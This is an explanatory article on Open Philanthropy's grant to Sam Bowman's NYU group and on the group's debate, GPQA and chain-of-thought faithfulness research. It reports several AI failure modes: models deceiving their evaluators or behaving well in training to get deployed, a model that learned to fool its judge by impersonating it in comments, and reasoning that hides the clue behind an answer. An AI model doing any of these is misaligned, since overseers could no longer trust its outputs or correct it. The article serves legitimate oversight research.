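# Open Philanthropy's funding of Sam Bowman's language model alignment research at New York University

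## What did Open Philanthropy fund at NYU, and how much did it pay?

In April 2022, Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, made a collective award to about two dozen recipients for research on AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its designers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. One recipient was Sam Bowman, who taught linguistics, data science and computer science at New York University (NYU) and ran a research group there on language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, Bowman said his group worked mainly on benchmarking, data collection, human feedback and empirical analysis, and left model design and theory to others. Open Philanthropy paid for a project on how people can supervise a language model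 that knows more than they do, including how they can check its work.

Open Philanthropy's public grants database has no separate figure for Bowman's share of the award. The closest figure is in a tax return from Good Ventures Foundation, which paid out the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. The foundation, whose directors include Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, has no full-time staff of its own, according to the OECD's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Its *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023 lists a payment of $1,000,000 to NYU for a "project on language model alignment research". The entry doesn't name a researcher, but Bowman is the likely recipient, inferred from the payment's purpose and the neighbouring entries. Open Philanthropy did not publish this sum as an award figure. A second grant, of $40,000,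 went to another organisation for a project that Bowman led.

### Checking work you could not do yourself

Suppose a driver takes a car with a grinding noise to a mechanic, who recommends a new gearbox. The driver cannot tell whether the car needs one. If the driver pays only when the noise stops, the mechanic might muffle it without fixing the fault. Paying according to how good the explanation sounds would reward a persuasive explanation even if it were wrong. The driver would like a mechanic who honestly tries to fix the car (the analogue of alignment), and in the meantime needs a way to monitor one who may not.

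Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people reliably supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides between them. For example, if one mechanic told a driver that the gearbox was faulty, a second would argue that it was sound and the car needed only fresh oil. Each mechanic would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The driver could not have found those mistakes alone, but proponents of debate hope it is easier to recognise a mistake when someone points it out.

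Sandwiching is a kind of experiment that tests whether the hope is justified. Non-experts answer questions using a knowledgeable but unreliable helper, and researchers check their answers against those of experts. In the car example, engineers would first strip down the gearbox and find the fault. Drivers who had not seen the result would question the mechanic and give a verdict, and the researchers would count how often the drivers agreed with the engineers. Without the engineers, nobody could tell whether the drivers had supervised the mechanic well or were merely satisfied. The method is called sandwiching because the mechanic knows more than the drivers but less than the engineers.

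### The request for proposals

Bowman's award came from a 2021 competition in which Open Philanthropy invited anyone, in a university, in industry or working alone, to propose alignment projects on deep learning systems (AI built from large neural networks). Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote the background section of its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, noting that their views might not represent the whole organisation's. They thought it plausible that AI systems would later this century do the vast majority of productive labour more cheaply than people. They worried that systems more capable than humans might acquire undesirable objectives and pursue power in ways nobody intended.

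An obvious way to give a neural network good objectives is to have human evaluators reward good behaviour during training. Beckstead and Bergal listed four ways in which this could fail:

- The behaviour may be too complex, or its consequences too slow to appear, for people to evaluate it. They called this inadequate human feedback.
- A system with a good model of its evaluators may deceive them, by acting in ways that look fine and are not.
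- A system may behave well throughout training and then, in an unfamiliar setting, competently pursue the wrong objective.
- A system may behave well in training on purpose, so that its developers deploy it.

Applicants had to fit their projects into one of four research directions. "Measuring and forecasting risks" covered experiments on failures such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward as specified by doing something unwanted. "Interpretability" covered work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. "Truthful and honest AI" covered work on systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe. Open Philanthropy placed Bowman under the remaining direction, "Techniques for enhancing human feedback", which addressed the first failure in the list.

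By default, an applicant could request at most $1 million for a project of at most two years. Open Philanthropy would consider a larger proposal if the applicant explained why the work could not fit within those limits. It extended the deadline from 10 January 2022 to 17 January. Applicants sent a CV, a budget and a project description of two to five pages, which had to explain how a good outcome would help avoid the failures above or otherwise make a loss of human influence less likely. Open Philanthropy expected to finish a first round of judging by late February and make final decisions by late March, which fits the April award date.

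Successful applicants had to send Open Philanthropy a three-page progress report every six months and a final report. The request contained no commitment to publish these reports. Open Philanthropy did not intend to renew the grants, though it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger, longer grants.

### Why a project on debate fitted

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the detailed description of Bowman's research direction. Her *Techniques for enhancing human feedback* starts with a model trained to maximise a simple measure such as quarterly profit. A sufficiently intelligent model could find perverse ways to raise that measure, such as stealing money. Human ratings would discourage blatant theft, but they might not discourage a set of complex financial contracts that amounted to theft, because the raters would not understand the contracts. Raters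 could mark down everything they failed to understand, but the resulting model would be much less useful, and a rival trained on profit alone might outcompete it.

The aim of this research direction was to find ways to give adequate feedback in domains where the model knows more than the people rating it. Cotra asked, for example, how raters who know no economics could reward a model for explaining economics accurately, and how they could reward a faithful translation from a language they cannot read. She also asked what happens in a negotiation game if lying wins more money and the raters cannot consistently detect the lies.

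Cotra's suggestions included training helper models to assist raters, such as by pointing out flaws or contradictions in another model's statements, and breaking a hard judgement into smaller questions that raters could answer with more confidence. Cotra also asked for automated checks to discard raters' less reliable judgements, and for experiments on whether a model trained on people's quick judgements would also satisfy the judgements people reach after hours of thought. Cotra was especially interested in proposals that adapted GPT-3 (then one of the leading language models) or a similar model, used non-experts to evaluate tasks that require expertise, such as legal or medical advice, or measured how results improved with the amount of human labour.

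Open Philanthropy's entry for the award describes Bowman's project only by the heading it is listed under. In a May 2022 recruitment notice, *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, Bowman wrote that the group's initial funding came from Open Philanthropy, for a starting project "inspired by AI Safety Via Debate", the 2018 paper in which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method. The notice also linked to very early results. The idea therefore did not originate with the grant, and some of the work began either before the April award or almost immediately after it.

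Debate closely fits Cotra's description. A debater who attacks an opponent's argument helps the judge in the way Cotra wanted a helper model to help a rater, and a judge who lacks the debaters' knowledge is like the non-expert whom Cotra wanted to see evaluating expert work. For its debate experiments, the group used QuALITY, which Bowman lists on a personal page at NYU. It is a set of multiple-choice questions that specialist writers composed about texts of roughly 5,000 words. Someone who has not read the text can serve as the non-expert, which costs far less than recruiting doctors or lawyers, and the text settles which answer is right.

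### One entry, three totals

Open Philanthropy listed all the successful projects in one database entry with a single total, which changed over time. Three versions of the entry are public. The earliest, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, has a 2022 copyright line and no revision note. In a later version, Open Philanthropy added that it had updated the amount in March 2024. The latest, on Good Ventures' website under the same title, has a note of an update in May 2025.

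| Version | Total | Recipients named | Evidence of its date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | $14,459,002 | 24 | Copyright line of 2022 |
| Middle | $15,700,072 | 23 | Note of an update in March 2024 |
| Latest | $16,604,737 | 24 | Note of an update in May 2025 |

The total rose by $1,241,070 and then by another $904,665. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures gave a reason. The second version omits four people whom the first listed without an institution (Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor) and adds three university researchers, Surya Ganguli at Stanford, Daniel Kang at Illinois and David Krueger at Cambridge. The latest version changes the list only by adding Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. New recipients may account for some of the growth, but the list got shorter when the total first rose, and supplements to existing projects could also have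 raised the total.

All three versions list Bowman under "Techniques for enhancing human feedback" and a second NYU researcher, He He, under "Truthful and honest AI". The two had separate awards within the same entry, and nothing connects either increase with Bowman's project.

Dividing the latest total by the 24 names listed gives about $692,000 each, but this is a poor estimate of Bowman's share. Every version of the list begins with "Recipients include", so it may omit some recipients. The same division applied to the earliest version gives about $602,000, so the estimate would have grown by $90,000 in three years even if Bowman had received no more money. The projects also differed widely in cost. In its 2022–23 tax return, Good Ventures Foundation reported $102,000 for Concordia University, for research on adversarial attacks on interpretability methods. This is presumably the award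 to Eugene Belilovsky, the one Concordia researcher in the entry. A payment of $260,499 to the Technion, for interpretability work on large language models, probably went to Belinkov's project.

The $1 million ceiling also doesn't show how much Bowman received. It was a default limit on requests, with room for exceptions, and the Concordia payment was about a tenth of it. Only a payment record could show whether he received exactly $1 million.

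### The payment in the tax return

The database's list of grants to NYU has nine entries from Open Philanthropy, on subjects including fish welfare, labour mobility and criminal sanctions. None is for Bowman's group. The largest, $2,077,350 for a benchmark of language models' cybersecurity abilities, is easy to mistake for the missing award because it falls under the same focus area, AI risk, but it funded a project that was not Bowman's. There is also an entry for exactly $1,000,000, but that money was for a consortium in social science genetics.

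The tax return has five payments to NYU in the year to June 2023:

| Purpose in the return | Amount | Counterpart in the database's NYU list |
|---|---|---|
| Project on language model alignment research | $1,000,000 | None |
| Project testing the truthfulness of AI systems | $965,795 | None |
| Evaluation of the Ethiopian urban expansion initiative | $450,000 | Yes, same amount |
| Wild animal welfare | $300,000 | Yes, same amount |
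| Project on policy-relevant quantitative estimates | $22,125 | None |

Two of the five payments concern AI, and the April 2022 entry lists two NYU researchers. The truthfulness project matches He He's heading almost word for word, which leaves the $1,000,000 payment for Bowman. The wording supports this match, because Open Philanthropy also used the phrase "language model alignment research" for its other grant to a project of Bowman's. Neither AI payment has a counterpart in the NYU list, which makes sense if both belong to the collective entry, but this is weak evidence on its own because the $22,125 payment has no counterpart either. The case is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of another NYU project that would fit as well.

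The $1,000,000 may not be the whole award, because the return covers only July 2022 to June 2023. Good Ventures had approved no further payment to NYU as of the end of June 2023, so no more instalments were scheduled at that date. But it could have made an earlier payment, since the award dates from April 2022, or added a supplement later. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page has separate returns for the years ending in June 2022 and June 2024, which would list any payments made in those years. No figure from NYU has turned up, and Bowman's page there mentions funding from Open Philanthropy without giving an amount.

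If the match is right, Bowman's project received at least $1,000,000, equal to the default ceiling and about 6 percent of the latest total for the entry. He He's project received at least $965,795.

### The smaller grant, and Bowman's other funders

In June 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended the $40,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university researchers, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research*. The three-year grant was to pay for a dataset and accompanying methods for language model alignment research, in a project led by Bowman. Open Philanthropy gave the same description on its own site. Both pages include a note that the amount was updated in April 2024, but neither includes the original amount, so it is unclear whether the grant grew or shrank.

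BERI received this money, so it does not belong in a total for NYU. The 2022–23 return lists no payment to BERI, but a payment made in June 2022, the month of the award, would appear in the previous year's return.

Bowman also had funders other than Open Philanthropy. In an undated news item on the NYU page, he announced new funding for data collection and crowdsourcing from the US National Science Foundation's CAREER programme, Google's Collabs programme and Open Philanthropy. He did not specify which Open Philanthropy grant he meant, and it may not be the one from April 2022, since an NYU profile page, *Sam Bowman*, dates the other two awards to 2021. Because several funders paid for overlapping kinds of work, the date and subject of a paper from the group are not enough to show that Open Philanthropy paid for it.

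NYU (2026) reported in July 2026 that Microsoft had given an unrestricted $25,000 to the Alignment Research Group, which Bowman had announced in 2022.

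## Did debate help people find the right answer?

In the group's first two experiments, both published in 2022, debate did not help. In the third, published in 2023, judges who heard two debaters chose the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for judges who heard a single adviser. The third experiment used a different form of debate and compared it with a different condition, so its result does not on its own show that the first two were wrong.

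All three experiments used QuALITY questions, mainly about short stories. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, a post from April 2022, Bowman wrote that a text took about 20 minutes to read and that unhurried readers answered about 90 percent of the questions correctly. He described the work as a step towards sandwiching, with reading time in place of expertise.

### One round of arguments

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes the first experiment. The researchers cut each question down to the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read the stories, most of them science fiction. A writer argued for one of the two answers in at most 500 characters and picked up to three supporting quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their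 answer, right or wrong. The published dataset has 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers.

One question asked what showed the humility of Si, a space pilot. The correct answer was that he did not realise people at a bar, the Kudos Room, would treat him as a celebrity. The writer defending it quoted his confusion when a woman there noticed his space pin. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending that answer quoted real passages in which Si settles for a modest income and does not share his employers' standards. Both arguments sound reasonable to someone who doesn't know the story. One quotation for the wrong answer arguably counts against it, because it shows that Si would have preferred a more tangible reward than the watch. But the writers worked independently, so neither could point out a weakness in the other's case.

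The judges were 194 online crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question, enough time to scan the whole story but not to read it. Some questions came with the story alone, some with quotations as well, and some with both quotations and arguments. Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations, which helped by pointing them to the right part of the story. Adding the arguments didn't improve accuracy further. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the quotations had done better than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference.

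Bowman took this as very slight evidence that debate is difficult to use in practice. The group had used human writers because the language models of the time handled long texts badly, so having a model write the arguments would not obviously have improved them. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, was glad the group had published an early negative result and thought QuALITY was a good test for more elaborate forms of debate. He strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions. He wrote that if they could not, he would significantly change his view of debate or of human reasoning.

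Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments with Christiano, was more doubtful about the task. In her trials on a short story, debaters often could not say why they believed a passage implied something. They were responding to style and word choice, and to prior expectations that they could not justify in a debate. The evidence might also be spread across ten quotations that each prove very little, so the honest debater has to estimate how much they add up to. Barnes guessed that Bowman's group had run into a different problem, which was that a single turn was too shallow. Bowman accepted that debate would fail on some questions. He wanted to know which kinds it could settle, and whether its failures would at least end in a draw instead of a wrong verdict.

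### A round of counter-arguments

In October 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest explanation for the failure, that nobody had answered the misleading arguments. The group hired writers to produce a counter-argument to each existing argument. They tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and raised the time limit to five minutes per judgment. Judges could still look at the story. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments. On other questions, they saw quotations without any arguments.

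Judges could also abstain. Under the simple incentive, abstaining was the better choice for anyone less than 60 percent sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75 percent because judges were overconfident.

| Incentive and judgment | Correct without arguments | Correct with arguments | Abstained without arguments | Abstained with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, first | 74.8% | 72.8% | 8.0% | 6.8% |
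| Simple, second | 74.8% | 72.2% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Stricter, first | 63.3% | 60.6% | 23.0% | 26.1% |
| Stricter, second | 66.7% | 64.7% | 19.6% | 22.0% |

The two-point gap in the first row suggests slight harm but is not statistically significant. The researchers used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's results across conditions and tests whether the average gap is large relative to how much it varies from judge to judge. With 16 judges at most, two points could easily be chance. When the researchers excluded abstentions, neither the arguments, the counter-arguments nor the incentive significantly changed how often judges were right.

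The arguments may have helped by an amount too small to detect with so few judges, although in all four rows the share of correct answers was lower with arguments. Poor writing is unlikely to explain the result, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. Bowman reported afterwards that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with limited time and discussion.

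### Debaters who had to defend their claims

In the third experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story at all and saw only the debaters' arguments and the quotations they chose to reveal. The quotations came to 3.5 percent of the story in an average debate. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the NYU debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument.

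Two debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns replying. After each round the judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped immediately at 50 percent would score −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who put 90 percent on the right answer would score about −0.25, and one who put 90 percent on the wrong answer about −3.4. The formula rewarded judges for reporting how uncertain they really were and for stopping when another round would tell them little.

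The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argued for a randomly assigned answer that was wrong half the time. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending, but not whether it was correct. A dishonest consultant could not refuse to answer questions, because refusing would reveal the dishonesty. To keep the amount of text equal, the consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to imitate the worst case of training on human ratings, where a model learns to sound right to people who cannot check its answers.

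Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 human debates and 74 percent of 96 human consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5 percent, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge scored above −1, the score available for guessing at the start.

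Judges were also better calibrated in debate, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The average gap between the two in final verdicts was 11 percentage points in human debate and 17 in consultancy. Judges were still overconfident when they felt most certain. In human debates where they were at least 95 percent confident, they were right 88 percent of the time.

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Human judges were right 78 percent of the time in debates between two copies of GPT-4, and 80 percent of the time when one copy acted as consultant. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it defended the right one (74 percent). Dishonest human consultants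 fooled them 40 percent of the time. The researchers inferred that as experts become more skilled, debate improves and consultancy gets worse. That is encouraging for the supervision of stronger systems, but it rests on a comparison of only two kinds of expert.

### Why the result changed

Michael and colleagues listed three differences from the 2022 experiments that might explain the better result:

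- Debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another reply.
- Judges could question the debaters and ask for particular evidence.
- Judges could not skim the story, so they had to rely on the debate.

The debaters were also more experienced. Because the group changed all of this at once, the experiment cannot show which change mattered.

The comparison also changed. In 2022 the group tested whether judges who could look at the text did better with arguments than without them. In 2023 it tested whether judges who could not look at the text did better with two opposed experts than with one unreliable expert. A judge with neither the story nor an expert could only guess, so a no-argument condition would have been too easy to beat. The 2023 study therefore did not repeat the test that debate had failed in 2022.

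The result also doesn't answer Barnes's objection, because a few short quotations could usually settle these questions. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition built from many examples, might not reduce to quotable evidence.

One reader of the paper argued that its main result showed almost nothing. The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between human debate and human consultancy (*p* = 0.04), and the reader suspected that academic incentives had led the authors to present a weak result as a promising one. Julian Michael, the lead author, replied that the result was positive. He said the team had most expected a difference in that comparison, and had little data because each human debate took about two person-hours. He also pointed out that debate has little room to help when the expert's only advantage is having read a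 short story.

The charge of spin is weak, because the group had just published two negative results under blunt titles. The statistical complaint is stronger. Michael confirmed that the team had not corrected for multiple tests, and correcting for even two comparisons would raise the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold. The team also developed the consultancy condition only in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates. Another author defended the finding, saying that he and Michael had judged 36 of the human debates without a mistake, so more careful judging could raise accuracy. The other judges, however, were right about 79 percent of the time. The two authors did less well in consultancy, so it is unclear how much of the ten-point gap depends on them. The study is best read as modest evidence in favour of debate, and it needed repeating.

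### Training models to win debates

To be useful for supervising AI systems, debate has to keep working when developers train those systems to win debates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested this on QuALITY with a small language model, Llama 3 8B, which debated copies of itself. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on verdicts from earlier debates, could not see the story.

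At each turn the debater wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The debate then continued separately from each one, and the judge's final confidence in that side became the speech's reward, *r*. Training pushed the debater to prefer the first speech with probability σ(7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the first speech left the judge 80 percent confident and the second 60 percent, the target probability was about 0.8. The debater learned only to persuade, because the training signal contained no information about which answers were correct.

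Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points after the researchers trained the debater. When they trained a consultant in the same way, the judge became easier to persuade but no more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had before training, while the trained consultant mostly repeated itself.

The researchers then tested variants of consultancy to see why debate did better. With one consultant, the judge was right 68 percent of the time. Averaging its verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, raised this to 72 percent, and showing it both cases side by side raised it to 75 percent. Full debate, in which each side could also reply to the other, reached 77 percent. Seven of the nine percentage points that debate gained over consultancy therefore came from showing the judge both cases, and debates with a single turn did as well as debates with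 two. These results count somewhat against the theory that debate works because debaters expose each other's lies. They also suggest that hiding the story mattered more to the 2023 result than adding rebuttals did, although small models may be poor at rebuttal.

### Tests where nothing is hidden

Akbir Khan and colleagues, including Bowman, had already reported in early 2024 that human judges reached 88 percent accuracy on QuALITY with debates between stronger AI models, compared with 76 percent with consultancy. Their judges could not see the story either. In such experiments debate may help mainly by supplying evidence, which is a narrower achievement than helping someone check a difficult argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges, in their 2024 paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When the judge had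 the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than the judge answering alone. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael called the lack of positive results on these other tasks "a little bit disappointing".

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal identified a condition that may explain the mixed record. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that saw the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with what *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is a fairer comparison because forcing a consultant to defend a falsehood half the time can make consultancy artificially weak.

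Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. It had no detectable effect in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In an online discussion of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a commenter objected that a critic that may agree with the proposer is closer to a grading aid than to adversarial debate. The researchers conceded that their version was not adversarial.

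In August 2026, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Trained alone, the model learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model was rewarded for criticising the first copy's solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was higher, at 74.7 percent against 72.6. But the researchers had to cap the length of the critiques, because otherwise the critic won nearly every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was correct.

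Two recent experiments again used human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) examines how accurately people judge factual claims about COVID-19, a subject they already have opinions about, unlike the plot of an obscure story. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after AI debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 507 participants who judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent in the basic debate condition and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent in consultancy, a change easily explained by chance. The 16-point gain somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group started below the level of guessing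 and the two groups' final scores differ by only about nine points. Still, debate had an advantage over consultancy, as the NYU group had found in 2023, this time with AI debaters and no text hidden from the judges.

Carro and colleagues found less consistent results when models replaced the human judges. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. A developer who wants to save money by automating the judge would have to test that particular model first.

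## What else did the group publish, and which papers credit the grant?

In the NYU debate studies, the experts' only advantage over the judges was having read a short story. Hiding a text is an easy way to create a gap in knowledge, but people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know far more physics or chemistry than they do. Members of the group therefore collected science questions, written by specialists, that outsiders can rarely answer even by searching the web. They also studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

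### Questions that a search engine can't answer

David Rein, a co-author of the 2023 debate study, led the work on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), also released in 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Specialists wrote the questions, and other people then tried to answer them. Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled non-experts got 34 percent, although they could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on average. Guessing would give 25 percent. GPT-4 scored 39 percent when the benchmark came out.

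Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* includes an example in which a chemist leaving a laboratory tells a colleague that the compounds are "on top of each other". The possible answers are that the compounds have similar polarities, boiling points or optical rotations, or that they are bonding to each other. A chemist would recognise a complaint about chromatography, a way of separating the substances in a mixture. Compounds of similar polarity travel about the same distance, so the first answer is right. Someone outside the field could look up all four possibilities and still not know which one the chemist meant.

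The web access matters because a real supervisor would have it too. If the non-experts had worked from memory, their low score might have shown only that they lacked facts anyone could look up. After half an hour of searching, they still scored only nine points above guessing, so ordinary checking would not tell them whether a model's answer was right. Belshaw notes in *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research* that the dataset was intended for research on models much more capable than the public ones of the time.

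In a sandwiching experiment with GPQA, non-experts would question a model and then choose an answer. A score still near 34 percent would mean that the model hadn't helped, while a score near the experts' would mean that the non-experts had picked up the model's correct information without accepting its mistakes. Non-experts had little to learn from GPT-4 in 2023, because it scored only five points higher than they did.

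The experts' answers, by contrast, were a check on the questions themselves. If a second expert independently reaches the writer's answer, the question probably has a single right answer. After people complained on Twitter about a faulty GPQA question, Rein wrote in NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?* that he was confident many more contained mistakes. Experts had agreed with the question writers 65 percent of the time, so up to 35 percent of the questions could be faulty. The true share is probably lower, because experts in the same subfield know different things, as Rein pointed out, and they get some good questions wrong.

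Model testers now mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. On Vals AI's tests, GPT-3.5 scored 31 percent, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o 50 percent, and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, 73 percent. As of September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45 percent. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on GPQA Diamond because the scores have saturated. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, lists it among the legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

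The experts scored 65 percent on the full set, but a question entered the Diamond subset only if both experts had answered it correctly. These figures therefore don't show that models beat experts by 30 points.

GPQA is no longer much use for measuring progress, but it could still be useful for research on oversight, because non-experts still can't check the answers and could now learn from models. However, a non-expert could score about 95 percent by trusting the model every time, which would not test supervision. Researchers would have to instruct the model to argue for wrong answers, as they did with consultants in the debate studies. Sandwiching also requires experts who outperform the model, and GPQA's experts may no longer qualify. Only the answer key would then be left to settle disagreements, and some of the few model answers still marked wrong may reflect errors in the key.

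### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

A supervisor who can't check an answer might still be able to check the reasoning behind it. Language models often do better when prompted to write out their reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. If the reasoning is faithful, meaning it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, a reader can search it for flaws or bad motives. In the post that launched the Alignment Research Group, published on an NYU site, Bowman asked how far a model's stated reasoning can diverge from its behaviour, and whether further training could limit the divergence.

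In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Bowman tested whether models' stated reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. They added a clue to the prompt that should not have affected the answer, then compared the model's responses with and without it. In one version, the prompt opened with worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested that a particular answer was correct. The models shifted towards the answer the clue pointed to and changed their reasoning to justify it, without mentioning the clue.

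All four researchers also worked on a follow-up, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, in which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) extended the test from three kinds of planted clue to nine, using GPT-3.5. They calculated a biased reasoning rate by taking how often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it and subtracting how often it gave that answer without the clue. GPT-3.5's rate was 23 points when a user suggested a wrong answer. A model would have that rate if, for example, it chose a wrong option 10 percent of the time without a clue and 33 percent of the time with one.

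The researchers then read 1,040 responses in which a model had followed the clue. For most kinds of clue, no response mentioned it. GPT-3.5 acknowledged a user's suggestion in 4 percent of cases, and a faulty argument in the prompt equally rarely.

The false explanations could be persuasive. For a question about what was most likely to strengthen economic growth, the right answer was investment tax credits. After seeing an example with a wrong label, GPT-3.5 chose a falling stock of capital goods. Its explanation was that a falling stock can mean businesses are investing in newer, more efficient technology. The argument is false but coherent, and a reader who knows no economics might accept it. Chua and colleagues found coherent but biased reasoning of this kind in 27.2 percent of GPT-3.5's responses to questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Human raters who reward convincing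 explanations could therefore train a model to produce more of this reasoning.

### Training a model to ignore the clue

Chua and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no correct answers. They had GPT-3.5 reason through a question with no clue in the prompt. They then added a user's suggestion in favour of a randomly chosen answer, and trained the model to give its original reasoning anyway. The suggestion was sometimes right, so the model could not succeed by always doing the opposite. They used 10,000 such pairs of prompts and responses, half with written reasoning, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions so the model would not forget how to follow them.

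The researchers trained the model with only one clue, the user's suggestion, phrased in many ways. They tested it with that clue and eight others, mostly on question sets not used in training. As a control, they trained another copy of GPT-3.5 on its own responses to prompts without clues.

| Planted clue | GPT-3.5 | Control | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
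| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black square beside the right answer in the examples, then beside a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Faulty argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight clues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The figures are biased reasoning rates, except those for "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, which show how often the model changed its answer. The rate for a user's suggestion fell by 86 percent. The average for the other eight clues fell by 37 percent, compared with 12 percent in the control, so most of that improvement came from the method rather than from extra training. The result for the black squares is the most encouraging, because a visual pattern has little in common with a user's opinion.

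Training barely helped with faulty arguments, perhaps because the model copies bad steps from them instead of fixing on an answer. It helped no more than the control did with the order of the options, because every multiple-choice question has some order and there was no extra text for the model to learn to ignore. The model also remained just as inconsistent when the researchers reworded a question. Accuracy on prompts without clues fell slightly, from 62.9 to 61.5 percent, and on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake it fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent.

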